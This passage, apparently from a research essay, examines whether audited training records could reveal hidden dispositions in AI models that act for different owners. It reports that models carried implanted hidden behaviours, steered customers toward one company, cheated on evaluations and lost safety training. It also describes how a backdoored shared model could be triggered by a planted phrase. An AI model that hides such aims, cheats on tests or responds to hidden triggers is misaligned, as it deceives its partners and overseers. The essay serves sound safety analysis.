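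Spot checks of this kind would probably miss a brief change. If a developer falsified one stretch in a hundred and the checker repeated ten at random, the chance of catching it would be 10%. In the earlier experiments, researchers implanted most of the hidden behaviours with a short extra round of training, so the checker might have to repeat almost everything. For a large model, only a well-funded institution could do that, and agents would have to trust its certificate. Developers would also want to keep their data private for commercial reasons, which is another argument for showing the record to an institution rather than to every prospective partner.

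The experiments provide only indirect evidence on how useful an accurate record would be. Automated auditors of the 2025 model succeeded partly by searching its training data, which openly described the flaws the model exploited. A record could also help establish what a model believes, by showing what it had to learn in order to do well in training. An agent with the Bird Labs model's record would have seen replies steering enterprise customers towards one company, so it would have known the goal and the setting in which to test for it.

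But a model's disposition may not be obvious from a record of what went into it. The 400 conversations that undid one model's safety training were harmless, so a checker who read them all would have found nothing wrong. The training method matters as well as the data, since only one of the two methods that Sheshadri and colleagues tried on Llama made it exploit the held-out flaws more often. The records of the leading models that cheated in the AI Security Institute's tests presumably contain no requests to cheat. A hidden exploiter could therefore have an accurate and innocent-looking record, either because its builder chose the data carefully or because nobody intended the disposition.

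A record is more useful if both sides agree to use the same model. Cooper and colleagues mention that the programs in their theory could be prompts that people write and language models interpret. Two owners could write their instructions in plain language, read each other's, and have one agreed model carry out both sets. Each side could check that both were using the same weights, so neither would have to interpret a stranger's network. An exploiter would then have to hide its intentions in text that its partner can read, or rely on a flaw in the shared model. A flaw is the more worrying possibility, because whoever trained the model might know of a phrase that changes its behaviour, and could put it in one side's instructions without the other side noticing.
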